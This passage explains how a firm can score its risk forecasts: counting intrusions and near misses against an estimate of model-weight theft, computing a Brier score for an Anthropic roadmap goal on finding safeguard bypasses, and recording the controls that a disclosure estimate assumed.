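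The firm therefore also scores attempts and near misses, which are more common. It expects two serious intrusions in five years. If it recorded six, that estimate would look too low, since six or more would occur less than 2% of the time if the estimate were right. At 1.2 intrusions a year, with the later steps unchanged, the annual rate of theft would be 1.2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.06. That is high enough for hardware protection of the weights to pay for itself, so the firm could correct its decision without waiting for a theft.

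Near misses provide less evidence about the later steps. If none of the six intruders reached the weights, the firm couldn't conclude that its estimate of one in four was too high, because that would happen 18% of the time even if the estimate were right. The firm also has to define a near miss in advance, or staff may count more after a worrying news story.

Assessors can score a forecast only if it states a probability. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes Anthropic's February 2026 goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding bypasses as all the participants in its bounty programme together. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it could do this by January 1, 2027, and completed the goal on October 6. The forecast's Brier score would be 0.16 if "moderate confidence" meant 60%, and 0.04 if it meant 80%.

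The firm must also record which controls each forecast assumed. Its 3% estimate for disclosures assumes that the identifiers are still in the notes. After the firm retrains the model, a year without a disclosure would be evidence about the new 0.9% estimate, and the firm would never find out whether 3% had been right.
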